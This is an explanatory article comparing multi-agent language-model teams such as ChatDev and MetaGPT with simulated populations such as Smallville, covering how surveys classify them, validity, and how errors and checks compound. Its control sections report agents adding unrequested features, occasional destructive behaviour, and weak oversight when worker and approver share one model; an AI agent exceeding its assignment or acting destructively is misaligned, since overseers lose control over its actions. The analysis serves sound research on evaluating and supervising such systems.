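# Task-solving and world-simulation systems built from language-model agents: how they differ and how their safety is judged

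## Agent teams and simulated populations: two examples

In a multi-agent language-model system, several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, exchange messages and act in a shared environment. Researchers have built such systems since about 2023 for two purposes, which *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls "problem solving" and "world simulation". Problem-solving systems carry out a task, most often writing software. World simulations let people observe how a simulated group behaves, such as the residents of a town or the participants in a market. They are different from "world models", which are neural networks that predict the next frames of a video or the movement of physical objects.

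A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so it answers a written instruction (a prompt) with a plausible continuation. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with standing instructions, a memory and often tools, so it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Memory is what the surrounding software stores and later puts back into the prompt, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can operate, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. A role is the job an agent holds in a team, such as tester. A persona is a description of the person an agent plays. An agent team is several agents working towards one shared result, and a simulated population is several agents that stand in for people so that somebody can study their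 behaviour.

### ChatDev and MetaGPT: a software company of agents

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets up a software company in which every employee is an agent. The user briefly describes a program, such as a Gomoku game, and agents with roles including chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester develop it. The work follows the waterfall model from software engineering, in which each stage finishes before the next one starts. The stages are design, coding and testing, though *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists a fourth for documentation. In the coding stage, agents write a first version and then fill in what is missing. Testing consists of a review, in which an agent reads the code, and a system test, in which the program runs.

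Each of the five subtasks is a conversation between two agents. An instructor states what to do next, an assistant replies with a solution, and they repeat this until two revisions leave the code unchanged or ten rounds have passed. Agents that simply trade replies tend to swap roles, repeat instructions and send empty answers, so Qian and colleagues open each subtask with fixed prompts that state the goal, the roles and the conditions for stopping. They also have the assistant ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing library, before it answers. Without that step, the share of programs with no placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%.

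Only the agreed solution moves on to the next phase. Leaving out the conversation that produced it keeps the prompts short. But presumably a misunderstanding in the design phase reaches the programmer as a settled decision, without the discussion that might have revealed it.

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the conversation between agents with structured documents. They compare free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as it passes along. A product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, a project manager divides up the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance agent writes tests. Each document follows a set format and goes into a shared message pool. Each agent takes the kinds of document relevant to its role from the pool and starts work once it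 has everything it depends on.

Both systems check code by running it. In ChatDev, Python's error messages go back to the tester and the programmer, who try again. The most common error, at 46%, was that the program relied on a module Python could not find. In the first versions of Hong and colleagues' system, agents checked the code only by reading it, and errors got through, so the team added execution. In the revised system, the engineer writes unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of the code), runs them, and makes up to three attempts at debugging. With execution, people made an average of 0.83 corrections (fixes of up to three lines) per project, compared with 2.25 without it.

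Measurements of the resulting software's quality vary a good deal depending on who made them. Qian and colleagues wrote 1,200 software requests and used them to compare ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent. All three ran on ChatGPT-3.5.

| System | No placeholder code left | Program runs | Similarity of code to request | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
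| GPT-Engineer | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| MetaGPT | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| ChatDev | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Hong and colleagues got the opposite ranking. On seven tasks, with people scoring each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, since MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5 in a side test on five tasks. Each group found its own system better on tasks it had collected itself, so neither ranking deserves much weight. Comparisons within one system are more reliable. Running the code helped in both systems, and when Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev's prompts, the share of programs that ran dropped from 88% to 58%.

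Researchers still organise teams this way. In *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (November 2025), agents with specialised roles pass documents through a waterfall process, from requirements to testing.

### Smallville: a town of 25 agents

A few months before ChatDev, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) used much the same language model to build a world simulation. Its setting, Smallville, is a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a café, a park, shops, a college and 25 residents. Each resident begins as one paragraph of text. John Lin's, for instance, describes a pharmacist who loves to help people and has a wife, a son and some neighbours. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores the pieces as his first memories.

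From then on everything the agent perceives goes into a "memory stream", a long list of plain-English records with the time of creation and of last use. The list soon outgrows what fits in a prompt, so the software has to select. Every record gets a score in the light of the current situation:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the record was last retrieved, so after a day without retrieval it is about 89% of its starting value. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is created; it gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. For relevance, the software converts the record and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely the lists align. It rescales the three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them with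 equal weight, and puts as many of the highest-scoring records into the prompt as will fit.

Agents that rely only on raw records behave shallowly. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often and hardly knew. To fix this, they added a summarising step called reflection. Once the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the latest 100 records and asks for the three most salient questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and has the model draw conclusions, citing the records it used. The conclusions go back into the stream as memories, and later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

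Planning works from the top down. The model first sketches the day in five to eight chunks, then breaks these into hours, then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan an agent chooses whatever seems plausible at the moment, and Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. At each time step the software also asks the model whether the agent should react to what it has just seen, and if so it rewrites the rest of the plan. (Park and colleagues add that words such as "choose" are shorthand here and imply no human-like agency.)

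They then let the town run for two game days. At the start only Sam knew he was standing for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. By the end eight agents knew of the candidacy and thirteen of the party, and the researchers traced each case to an actual conversation in the agent's memory. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from roughly 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. Isabella invited twelve agents and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited a conflicting commitment in later interviews, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. For the party, the researchers had scripted only Isabella's intention to hold it and the crush that one guest, Maria, had on another.

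Other errors also matter to anyone who wants to learn about people from such a town. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into single-person bathrooms that were already occupied. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. The agents were also too polite, probably because developers train chat models to be agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading, and eventually began to say she was interested in literature.

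The approach spread quickly. In 2024 Guo and colleagues listed simulations of societies, financial markets, government policies and games, and by 2026 a separate body of research compared simulated people with real ones.

### What the products can be checked against

ChatDev produces a program and Smallville produces a record of behaviour, but both prompt a language model to play a role. Hong and colleagues describe MetaGPT as a simulated company, analogous to a simulated town. ChatDev and Smallville differ in what an outsider can compare their output with.

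People can judge a program's **correctness** by checking whether it does what was requested, but this is often difficult. Qian and colleagues considered it impractical to write test cases for many kinds of software, especially programs with complex interfaces, so they measured whether a program runs and whether its text resembles the request. One failure they describe, an information system that returns fixed values instead of reading a database, could still run. Tests written by the agent team can also miss errors. In MetaGPT's worked example, the requirements document asks for a colour meter that updates its reading as it moves across the screen. The printed test file checks that the colour starts as black and that a stored colour can be read back, but neither check tests whether the reading updates as the meter moves. Other agents are not dependable reviewers either. Chen, Su and colleagues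 (2023) found in *AgentVerse* that about 10% of their GPT-3.5 teams' errors on a set of mathematics problems arose when an agent with the right answer accepted wrong feedback from another agent. Their GPT-4 teams did not show this pattern.

If the program is wrong, the harm falls on whoever uses or depends on it. Qian and colleagues consider their system better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications, and using it only for prototypes limits the harm.

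A team also acts while it works, which raises the question of **control**, or whether people can keep the team within its assignment, see what it does and stop it. ChatDev's agents often added features that no one had requested, such as a graphical interface or harder game levels. Qian and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, which it is in a toy game, but it would be a fault in a team with access to a company's live systems. Chen and colleagues report occasional "destructive behaviors" among agents that cooperated on tool use and in the game Minecraft. Hong and colleagues write that people can start, watch and halt MetaGPT with the highest level of control, but their list of limitations names interrupting an individual agent as a key challenge for users. The two statements are compatible because halting the whole team is easier than interrupting one agent, but a supervisor will often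 need to interrupt just one.

Smallville was not given a task, so its record cannot be judged by whether a task was completed. Whether thirteen is the right number of agents to have heard about a party depends on what the number is used for. Concluding that news would spread through half of a real town in two days would require a comparison with real towns. This is a question of **validity**, or whether what the simulated people do supports a conclusion about real ones. Park and colleagues measured believability instead, by having 100 people rank answers to interview questions from five sources: the full system, three versions with parts of the memory switched off, and human crowdworkers who wrote in the character's voice. They did not claim validity. The full system came first and the crowdworkers fourth, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers were a modest baseline.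 The result is a good reason to distinguish believability from validity, since a ranking that puts software above humans can hardly measure likeness to humans. The agents' politeness also affects how many of them hear about a party and agree to come, because people who seldom say no will pass on and accept invitations more readily than people in most towns would.

Errors of this kind harm people who never use the system, because designers and officials who rely on a simulated public make decisions for the real one. Park and colleagues expect the simulation to be least believable for marginalised groups, about whom the models have less data. They say generative agents should never substitute for real human input in a study.

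**Misuse** is a different risk because it does harm when the simulation works. An agent that passes for a person can be used to deceive people, and Park and colleagues name deepfakes, misinformation and tailored persuasion as examples. More believable agents make this risk worse. They propose that platforms log the agents' inputs and outputs, which would help detect abuse after the fact. They add that the year or so they spent building the architecture may deter some people, but they also published the code, which weakens that deterrent considerably.

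## How the survey literature draws the line

Surveys usually classify multi-agent systems by whether the agents share a goal, why the system was built, or how tightly the researchers script it. They seldom start from what the output can be checked against. Most of the usual criteria put ChatDev and Smallville in different categories, but they give conflicting classifications for games, trading systems and simulated hospitals. A reader who adopts a survey's label without checking the criterion behind it may therefore ask the wrong safety question about a system.

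### Whether the agents share a goal

When Chen and colleagues released the AgentVerse software in May 2023, it supported only simulation. That October they rebuilt it to support both simulation and task-solving environments. The documentation from that period describes simulation as "without a predefined goal" and task-solving as "with a specific goal".

The two kinds of system differ in what a user must supply to start them. One simulation is a class on language processing, with one agent as the professor and eight as students who raise their hands before they speak. To run it, the user names only the scenario. The documentation's worked example, a smaller class of three, has settings for the order of speaking, who sees which message and the maximum number of turns (ten), but none for a result the class should reach. To run a task-solving team on HumanEval, a public collection of programming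 problems, the user also has to point to the file of problems, so the team starts with tasks it can get right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues did not apply the criterion consistently to their own examples. In one demonstration, a code writer works on a programming problem, repeatedly revising its code in response to comments from a tester and a reviewer. In another, a chief database administrator watches a database for trouble such as slow queries, calls in specialist agents to find the cause and sends the user a report. Both teams have a specific goal, yet the user starts them with the simulation command. This is probably because both demonstrations date from June 2023, before the rebuild. Still, the same program could run a class and a software team, and the label depended on when somebody filed the example.

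It is also unclear whose goal counts. The demonstrations include the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players can cooperate for a joint benefit or betray each other for private gain. The players have individual goals but no shared one. In Smallville, Isabella had the goal of giving a party. So the criterion works only if "goal" means a result that the whole group has to produce.

In later documentation, Chen and colleagues define task-solving systems as ones where agents accomplish tasks together, and simulations as ones where users observe the agents or interact with them. These definitions no longer use the word "goal", and the definition of simulation depends on what people outside the system do. It fits the Prisoner's Dilemma better, but users can also observe agents working on a task, so it excludes few task-solving systems.

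### Why somebody built the system

Guo and colleagues sort systems by why people build them. In their account, people build problem-solving systems to combine agents with specialised expertise, and world simulations because language models are good at playing roles. They list four domains for problem solving: software development, embodied agents (mostly robots), science experiments and science debate. They list seven for world simulation: society, gaming, psychology, economy, recommender systems, policy making and the spread of disease. They describe 11 problem-solving entries and 20 simulation entries under the same headings, so readers can compare the two groups.

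| Heading | Problem-solving entries | Simulation entries |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Software sandbox, physical world, or none | Nearly always a sandbox or none |
| Source of the agents' profiles | The designers, sometimes with a model's help | The designers or a model, and existing datasets in three entries |
| Relationship between agents | Cooperation or debate | Also competition, as in games and markets; blank in seven entries |
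| Who talks to whom | Layered, centralised, decentralised, or through a shared pool | Decentralised in every entry that is not blank |
| Feedback to the agents | From the environment, from other agents and, in three entries, from people | From the environment and from other agents |

Some of these differences follow from the systems' purposes. A software tester's role description only has to make the agent useful, while a simulated film viewer has to resemble a real person. Agent4Rec, a test bed for recommender systems, therefore bases its 1,000 agents on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. Communication also depends on purpose. Agents in a software team pass work down through layers, whereas agents in a simulated town converse without anyone directing them.

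The blanks are harder to interpret because they appear whether or not the agents communicate. All five society simulations, including Smallville, have a dash for how the agents relate and another for who talks to whom. Guo and colleagues explain that a dash marks something the original work does not specifically mention. Smallville's agents talk to each other all day. A plausible reason for their dashes is that "cooperative", "debate" and "competitive" all describe a joint undertaking, and neighbours chatting in a café have none. Agent4Rec has the same two dashes because its thousand simulated viewers never communicate.

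The feedback heading has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues write that some simulations give agents no feedback because the researchers want to analyse the outcome, not improve the agents' planning. Their example is simulating how something propagates. Yet none of their 31 entries has "none" under feedback, and the nearest case, a simulation of how emotions spread through a social network, has feedback from interaction between agents. The systems they list therefore show a weaker contrast than their text describes.

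Human feedback separates task-solving systems from simulations more clearly. Guo and colleagues record it for ChatDev, for MetaGPT and for a system in which agents and chemists together improve the synthesis of complex materials, but for no simulation. They explain that human experts are central to science teams because experiments are expensive and language models produce false information. This is an early form of the previous section's question of control, in that people build in supervision where mistakes have consequences for them. Three entries out of 11 is a small base, though, and the debate systems have no human feedback either.

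The environment heading hardly separates task-solving systems from world-simulation systems. The four debate systems and three of the five society simulations have no environment outside the conversation.

### Games, trading systems and a third use

Guo and colleagues' division between the two motivations does not fit every entry they list. Their "economy" category includes three simulated economies (a macroeconomy, a market for information and a town with competing restaurants) and one framework whose stated goal is to improve financial trading. They credit that framework with more robust decisions, which is a claim about performance. It is also the only simulation entry with a "physical" environment, their term for the real world, and the only one whose agents do nothing but debate, as the agents in science debates do. By motivation it belongs with problem solving, and they presumably placed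 it among the simulations because of its subject.

Games are a larger exception. Guo and colleagues place them under simulation because games mimic human interaction and suit tests of game theory. But several of their examples were built to measure or improve the agents, rather than to complete a useful task or predict how people behave. They include a benchmark based on the hidden-role game Avalon, a method that helps agents see through deception in the same game, and a variant of the board game Diplomacy that its developers hope will make AI systems better at cooperating.

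*A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024; the lead author is not the Chen of AgentVerse) derives three uses from 125 papers, mostly from the leading AI conferences of 2023 and 2024: solving complex tasks, simulating specific scenarios and evaluating agents. It makes evaluation a separate category because questions in a fixed test can leak into a model's training data, after which a good score may reflect memory. An agent that has to deal with other agents faces a situation that changes as they respond, which is harder to memorise. The survey also puts training in this category, although it is a different activity from evaluation. In training, a group of agents produces the examples or rewards from which a model learns.

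The three uses overlap a good deal in the survey. Werewolf is a party game in which a few players secretly play werewolves and the others try to find them out. Chen and colleagues cite it as a way to measure task performance by win rate, as a social simulation, and as a way to test and train agents' strategy. Smallville appears as a simulation of society and also in their discussion of how to evaluate task systems, because Park and colleagues ranked its agents' answers and a ranking gives a score. The survey also classifies a hospital built to train doctor agents as a simulation, although the third category includes training.

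In one case the overlap led to a factual slip, or at least a misleading sentence. Chen and colleagues describe studies that compare how information spreads in a simulation with how it spreads in reality, and add that Smallville used a similar approach. In Smallville, Park and colleagues counted how many agents had heard about the party and the candidacy, but they had no real town to compare the counts with.

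The two surveys also disagree with each other about the same material:

- Overcooked is a cooking game in which the players prepare and serve dishes together. Guo and colleagues list it among the benchmarks for world simulation, and Chen and colleagues list it as a benchmark for a task-solving system.
- ChatEval is a panel of agents that debates which of two texts is better. Guo and colleagues put it under problem solving, and Chen and colleagues put it under evaluation.

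Each of these placements is defensible. The ChatEval panel, for example, has a task, which is evaluation. But the number of papers in each category depends partly on the surveyors' judgements, so it is an imperfect guide to where the field is going.

Both surveys are good evidence of how researchers group and describe their systems, but not that the groups behave differently. Guo and colleagues drew on what each system's developers had written, and a label such as "decentralised" records a design choice. Testing whether agent teams and simulated populations behave differently would require running both on the same model, with the same memory and pattern of communication, and changing only the agents' purpose. Neither survey reports such an experiment. Chen and colleagues write that researchers cannot compare even systems of the same kind, because they lack a common benchmark. Their sample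 also leans towards computer science, and they acknowledge that they may have missed important work published elsewhere. The most likely omissions are simulations in social science journals.

### Schemes that cut elsewhere

Some surveys treat task-solving teams as a kind of simulation. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts simulations by how much of society they model. Individual simulation imitates one person or one demographic group. Scenario simulation puts a small group of agents in a setting with a specific goal, such as software development, question answering or paper reviewing. Society simulation models larger and more varied populations. Larger simulations need more diversity among their agents and less precision about each one.

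This scheme is useful for anyone interested in validity, because it links the size of a simulation to the accuracy that each simulated person needs. It works badly for task teams. It treats a software team as a simulation of a software company, which is how Hong and colleagues describe MetaGPT, but the customer needs a working program, however closely the agents resemble programmers. The scheme also classifies Smallville oddly. Mou and colleagues list Park and colleagues' generative agents among individual simulations, which they define as having no interaction between agents. They were probably interested in the design of the single agent, with its memory and reflection, which does fit the category.

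A scheme from 2025 sorts the people who use these systems. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, describe Concordia, a software library in which language-model agents play characters and another model, the Game Master, narrates the rest of the world. They borrow their categories from an essay by the game designer Ron Edwards on why people play tabletop role-playing games:

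- The evaluationist wants to find out which AI system is better. This user needs standard scenarios, clear measures of success and the same conditions for everyone.
- The dramatist wants a good story and will accept inconsistencies that make the story better.
- The simulationist wants a "pocket universe" that behaves like the real one, with predictions that can be checked against events.

Edwards used his categories to describe game systems, whereas Vezhnevets and colleagues say that theirs describe what a user intends, and that one library can serve all three kinds of user. A single scenario cannot serve them equally well, because improving it for one tends to make it worse for another. For example, a Game Master that bends events to suit the plot spoils the scenario as a model of cause and effect.

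The most useful part of this scheme is its separation of dramatist from simulationist, which the two-way surveys lack. Two simulated towns can look the same on screen even though one has to be entertaining and the other accurate. Park and colleagues tested Smallville for believability, which is closer to the dramatist's standard than to the simulationist's.

Vezhnevets and colleagues mention teamwork on problems in their introduction as one use of multi-agent systems, but none of their three motives covers it. Someone who asks ChatDev for a Gomoku game wants the game, not a ranking of models, a story about a software company or a prediction about real ones. Vezhnevets and colleagues treat the production of training data as a concern that runs through all three motives, since the data always has to suit some purpose. Chen and colleagues put training under evaluation, so the two papers again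 classify the same activity differently.

The most recent of these schemes, in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is based on how much the researchers control. The book first separates agents that assist a human user from agents that interact with each other, which puts agent teams and simulated populations in the same group. It then arranges that group along a spectrum. At one end, every agent has a role, which may consist of a persona, an objective and an interaction protocol, and researchers ask how well the arrangement performs. At the other end, researchers place agents in an open environment and look for habits, conventions and group structure that nobody assigned. The book describes work at that end as closer to ethnography than to benchmarking.

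ChatDev and MetaGPT sit at the scripted end and Smallville near the open one. The scripted end also includes a simulated prison, because researchers assigned the agents their parts as guards and prisoners. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the prison in the same chapter as ChatDev and MetaGPT, so they have to distinguish by purpose again within the scripted end, separating work that assigns roles to solve a task from work that assigns roles to study social behaviour. Smallville is only partly unscripted, since its agents all have personas and a prompt set up the Valentine's party. Van Duijn and colleagues acknowledge this and call the town semi-autonomous.

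"Emergent" is also a difficult category to apply, because behaviour that researchers did not script may still come from the training data. Language models are trained on text about farmers, guards, taxes and elections. When agents in an open world take up such roles, they may be working out a division of labour or repeating a familiar one, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that an observer can hardly tell which.

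Their borderline case is AgentVerse's task-solving framework. Its team of agents works through four prescribed stages, from recruiting experts to evaluating the result, so it belongs at the scripted end. But within those stages, agents offered help unasked and changed course when others criticised them, and some behaved destructively. This was observed in one system, with no simulated population for comparison. Still, researchers hope to find this sort of conduct in simulated societies, so anyone claiming that the two kinds of system behave differently would have to explain why it appeared in a task team.

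### The criteria compared

| Criterion | Groups it produces | Systems it misplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal (early AgentVerse documentation) | With a goal; without one | A simulated town government that deals with polluted water becomes a task team |
| Purpose (Guo and colleagues; the survey by Chen and colleagues) | Problem solving; simulation; in the later survey also evaluation | A trading system counts as a simulation, and Werewolf counts as all three |
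| Scale and precision (Mou and colleagues) | Individual; scenario; society | Software teams become simulations |
| The user's motive (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | Evaluationist; dramatist; simulationist | Task teams have no place |
| Researchers' control (van Duijn and colleagues) | A spectrum from scripted to open | A simulated prison sits beside software companies |
| What the output is compared with | A requirement; real people | Stories have no place, and a hospital that trains doctor agents has two |

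The example of the town with polluted water, from Guo and colleagues' survey, shows that a shared goal is not enough to make a system task-solving. The agents, who include residents, a township head and an adviser, have to handle the crisis together, but the researchers wanted to see how a government might respond and how information would travel among the residents. If the agents solved the crisis in a way no real township would, they would have succeeded as a task team but failed as a simulation.

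Classifying by purpose handles that case correctly, and its errors with trading and Werewolf come partly from misapplying it. Guo and colleagues' own definition puts the trading framework under problem solving. Werewolf is a deeper problem because the same game serves several purposes, however carefully it is classified. The criterion also depends on what developers say they intended, but a system's behaviour stays the same when a new user puts it to another use.

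Comparing the output with something outside the system avoids that dependence, and the surveys move towards this when they discuss evaluation. Guo and colleagues write that problem-solving datasets test planning and reasoning, while simulation datasets test how well the simulated world matches the real one or help to analyse the agents' behaviour. They give download links for all 13 of their problem-solving datasets but only 7 of their 15 simulation datasets, so even in 2024 simulations were harder for outsiders to check. Many of those 15 are games such as Avalon, which involve no data about real people. Chen and colleagues judge task systems by performance and running costs, and simulations by their consistency with the real situation.

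The criterion identifies which comparison is relevant to a given claim, though that comparison may be difficult or may not have been made. One system can support several claims. ChatDev, for instance, would move from task-solving to world simulation if a management researcher used its transcripts as evidence about how people in software companies talk. The transcripts could be worthless for that purpose even if the program ChatDev wrote were flawless, because Qian and colleagues wrote the prompts to keep agents from swapping roles and repeating themselves.

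Two kinds of system don't fit a division between those judged against requirements and those judged against real people. When a dramatist uses agents to produce a story, the story has to satisfy a reader, and neither a correct answer nor human data can settle whether it does. Some researchers also study groups of AI agents for their own sake, so the agents' behaviour is the finding, and a lack of resemblance to people is not a defect.

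## What theory says can go wrong in each kind

When every part of a team's work must be right, each extra agent adds another chance of a mistake. Adding agents to a simulated poll makes the average answer vary less, but it doesn't remove the model's bias towards particular answers. Both effects follow from basic probability, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not measured.

### How errors compound in a team

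Suppose a team splits a task into five subtasks and gives one to each agent. Each agent fails with probability 0.05, nobody checks the work, and one bad part spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, all five parts are right with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. The whole therefore fails with probability 0.23, about 4.5 times the rate for one part. For n agents that each fail with probability p:

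P(whole fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Banu (2026) derives this in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and shows that the whole can fail at most n times as often as one part, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Most of this single-author preprint compares agent software with gene regulation, but the derivation doesn't depend on that comparison.

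If a checker catches 80% of the errors and the team repairs those, an error gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the whole fails with probability 1 − 0.99^5, or about 0.05. With a detection rate of d, Banu's ceiling falls from n to n(1 − d), here from 5 to 1.

The factor of 4.5 compares the team's failure rate on the whole task with one member's failure rate on one of its five parts. It measures error amplification only if a lone agent would fail at the whole task as rarely as a team member fails at one part. A lone agent that has to do all five parts, with the same risk on each, also fails 23% of the time. The formula applies to any long piece of unchecked work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a single run, where with 99% reliability per step the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

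A team does worse than a lone agent only if dividing the work adds new errors. Banu describes one way this happens when the steps of a task depend on each other. Each agent passes on a summary, and the next agent can't recover what the summary left out. ChatDev's agents run this risk, since they hand over only the agreed solution. Handovers also take extra computation. In Banu's example, a lone agent uses 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to fix a bug in three steps, while three agents use 390 because of the two handovers. Splitting the work makes more sense when the parts are independent, or when an extra agent has information or tools the others lack.

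### What happens when the agents share one model

Banu's calculation assumes that agents err independently and that the checker's detection rate is constant. Both assumptions are doubtful if every agent runs on the same model, because whatever misled the worker may mislead the checker too. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) represents this by multiplying the detection rate by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability that worker and checker share the cause of the failure. If ρ is one half, the 80% checker catches only 40% of errors, and the whole system fails with probability 0.14 instead of 0.05.

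Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. Banu cites Knight and Leveson, who found that independently developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. He concludes that a second agent is a weaker safeguard than a check that need not make the same kinds of mistakes as a language model, such as running the code. This fits the results from ChatDev and MetaGPT, where running the code revealed errors that agents had missed when reading it.

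Shared errors among the workers can make the whole system fail less often. If each of five agents fails 5% of the time, the whole fails 5% of the time when their errors always coincide, about 23% when the errors are independent, and 25% when they never coincide, so independent errors are already close to the worst case. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) also warns that correlated errors can push the true chance of a flawless output above or below the formula's value. When the agents share errors, they all fail at once, so comparing their parts of the work won't reveal the problem.

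The detection rate may also fall as work passes from one agent to the next. *Maat* (2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a discount, after which the agents downstream produce a well-formed invoice for the wrong amount. The error is then harder to see because the later work is consistent with it, so *Maat* recommends checking at each handover instead of only at the end. Some evidence also suggests that one error makes the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when GPT-4 edited code in a system called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks would produce the same pattern, though, so this doesn't establish that the first error caused the later ones.

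A checker can also do damage. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the condition under which checking helps. In it, c is the share of errors the checker catches, r the share of those that get fixed, f the share of correct parts it wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the "correction" breaks. Here p is the probability that a step is right:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

If every error the 80% checker catches gets fixed, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04. If the checker also flags 10% of the correct parts, and half of those get broken, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0475. The five-part task then fails with probability 0.26, which is worse than with no checker. Because most parts start out correct, even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. The GPT-3.5 teams in AgentVerse that gave up right answers after wrong feedback had this problem.

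The same arithmetic applies to control. If a team may act only after a second agent approves, a harmful action requires both a bad proposal and a mistaken approval. This makes harmful actions much less likely if the two errors are independent, but hardly helps if the same thing fools both agents. Measurements of error amplification vary a good deal with the task and how the team is organised, and Banu warns against inferring values of n or d from them.

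### Why a larger simulated population doesn't help

Now suppose that 50% of real people support a proposal, but simulated people lean to 56%. A standard result in statistics splits the expected error of such a poll into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias is the distance between the value the simulation settles on and the truth, here 6 percentage points. Variance measures how much individual answers differ, and n is the number of agents. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the table, the margin is the range that would contain about 95% of repeated runs, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

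| Who answers | Typical result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated people | 56% ± 10 | 7.8 points |
| 10,000 simulated people | 56% ± 1 | 6.0 points |
| 1,000,000 simulated people | 56% ± 0.1 | 6.0 points |
| 100 real people, chosen at random | 50% ± 10 | 5.0 points |

The margin of error is wide enough to include the true value with 100 agents but not with 10,000, so a reader who takes the larger run's margin at face value will be more confident and still wrong. In this example, about 70 randomly chosen people who answer honestly give a smaller typical error than any number of agents.

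The lean could come from how developers train the models. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, explain that training rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones, so agents with different personas drift towards an "average persona". Later training on human feedback can also shift the models' opinions. Measuring the gaps between simulated and real people requires comparisons with human data.

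A biased simulation can still estimate a campaign's effect correctly, but only if the bias is the same with and without the campaign. For example, if a campaign raises real support from 50% to 54% and simulated support from 56% to 60%, both rise by four points. Nobody can establish from the simulation alone that the bias stays the same.

The formula also assumes that agents answer separately. When they interact, the size of the population can change the outcome. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, note that a rare subgroup can set off a cascade and that a few well-connected people can decide a result. A small run may leave these people out, or produce an apparent effect that disappears at larger scale. Li and Tao therefore treat the number of agents as a modelling decision, not just a budget one. Adding agents can help with this problem,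 but it doesn't remove bias.

### Reproducing a pattern is not explaining it

A simulation that has no such lean and reproduces a known social pattern perfectly may still misrepresent why the pattern occurs. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, take an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way.

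In a traditional agent-based model, a programmer writes rules for many simulated individuals and watches what the group does. If the expected pattern appears, the rules are one possible cause, but other rules might produce the same pattern. The cause is even harder to identify with language models, because nobody wrote the rules. The pattern might come from what the model learned about human behaviour, but it might also come from the wording of the prompts or from something in the training data unrelated to the hypothesis.

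Zhao and colleagues propose a scale with four levels, based on how much the researchers have committed themselves to. They illustrate it with a hypothetical simulation of opinions on a social media platform:

- **Level 0:** Agents post and reply freely, and the researchers have no particular phenomenon in mind.
- **Level 1:** The researchers define a target, such as the clustering of sentiment scores over time, and the simulation produces it.
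- **Level 2:** They state which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes. For instance, they propose that agents engage with views they already hold and that the feed amplifies popular posts.
- **Level 3:** They add evidence, such as starting opinions taken from a real survey, or a test in which weaker amplification reduces polarisation, as earlier studies of real platforms would suggest.

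Each level adds something that could be false. A simulation can reach Level 3 with poor evidence, because the scale has no standard for how much evidence is enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the scale needs refining.

Many published simulations remain low on the scale. Zhao and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on believability for validation, which supports Level 1 at most. Zhao and colleagues also find that researchers often test individual agents and then draw conclusions about the group. For example, the believability ranking of Smallville's agents can't support a conclusion about the whole town.

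Whether this matters depends on the question. A barometer helps forecast the weather but doesn't cause it. Likewise, a Level 1 simulation can be a decent forecasting tool in situations like those where someone has checked it. But predicting what would happen under a new policy requires knowing which parts of the simulation are causes, and Level 1 status doesn't establish that.

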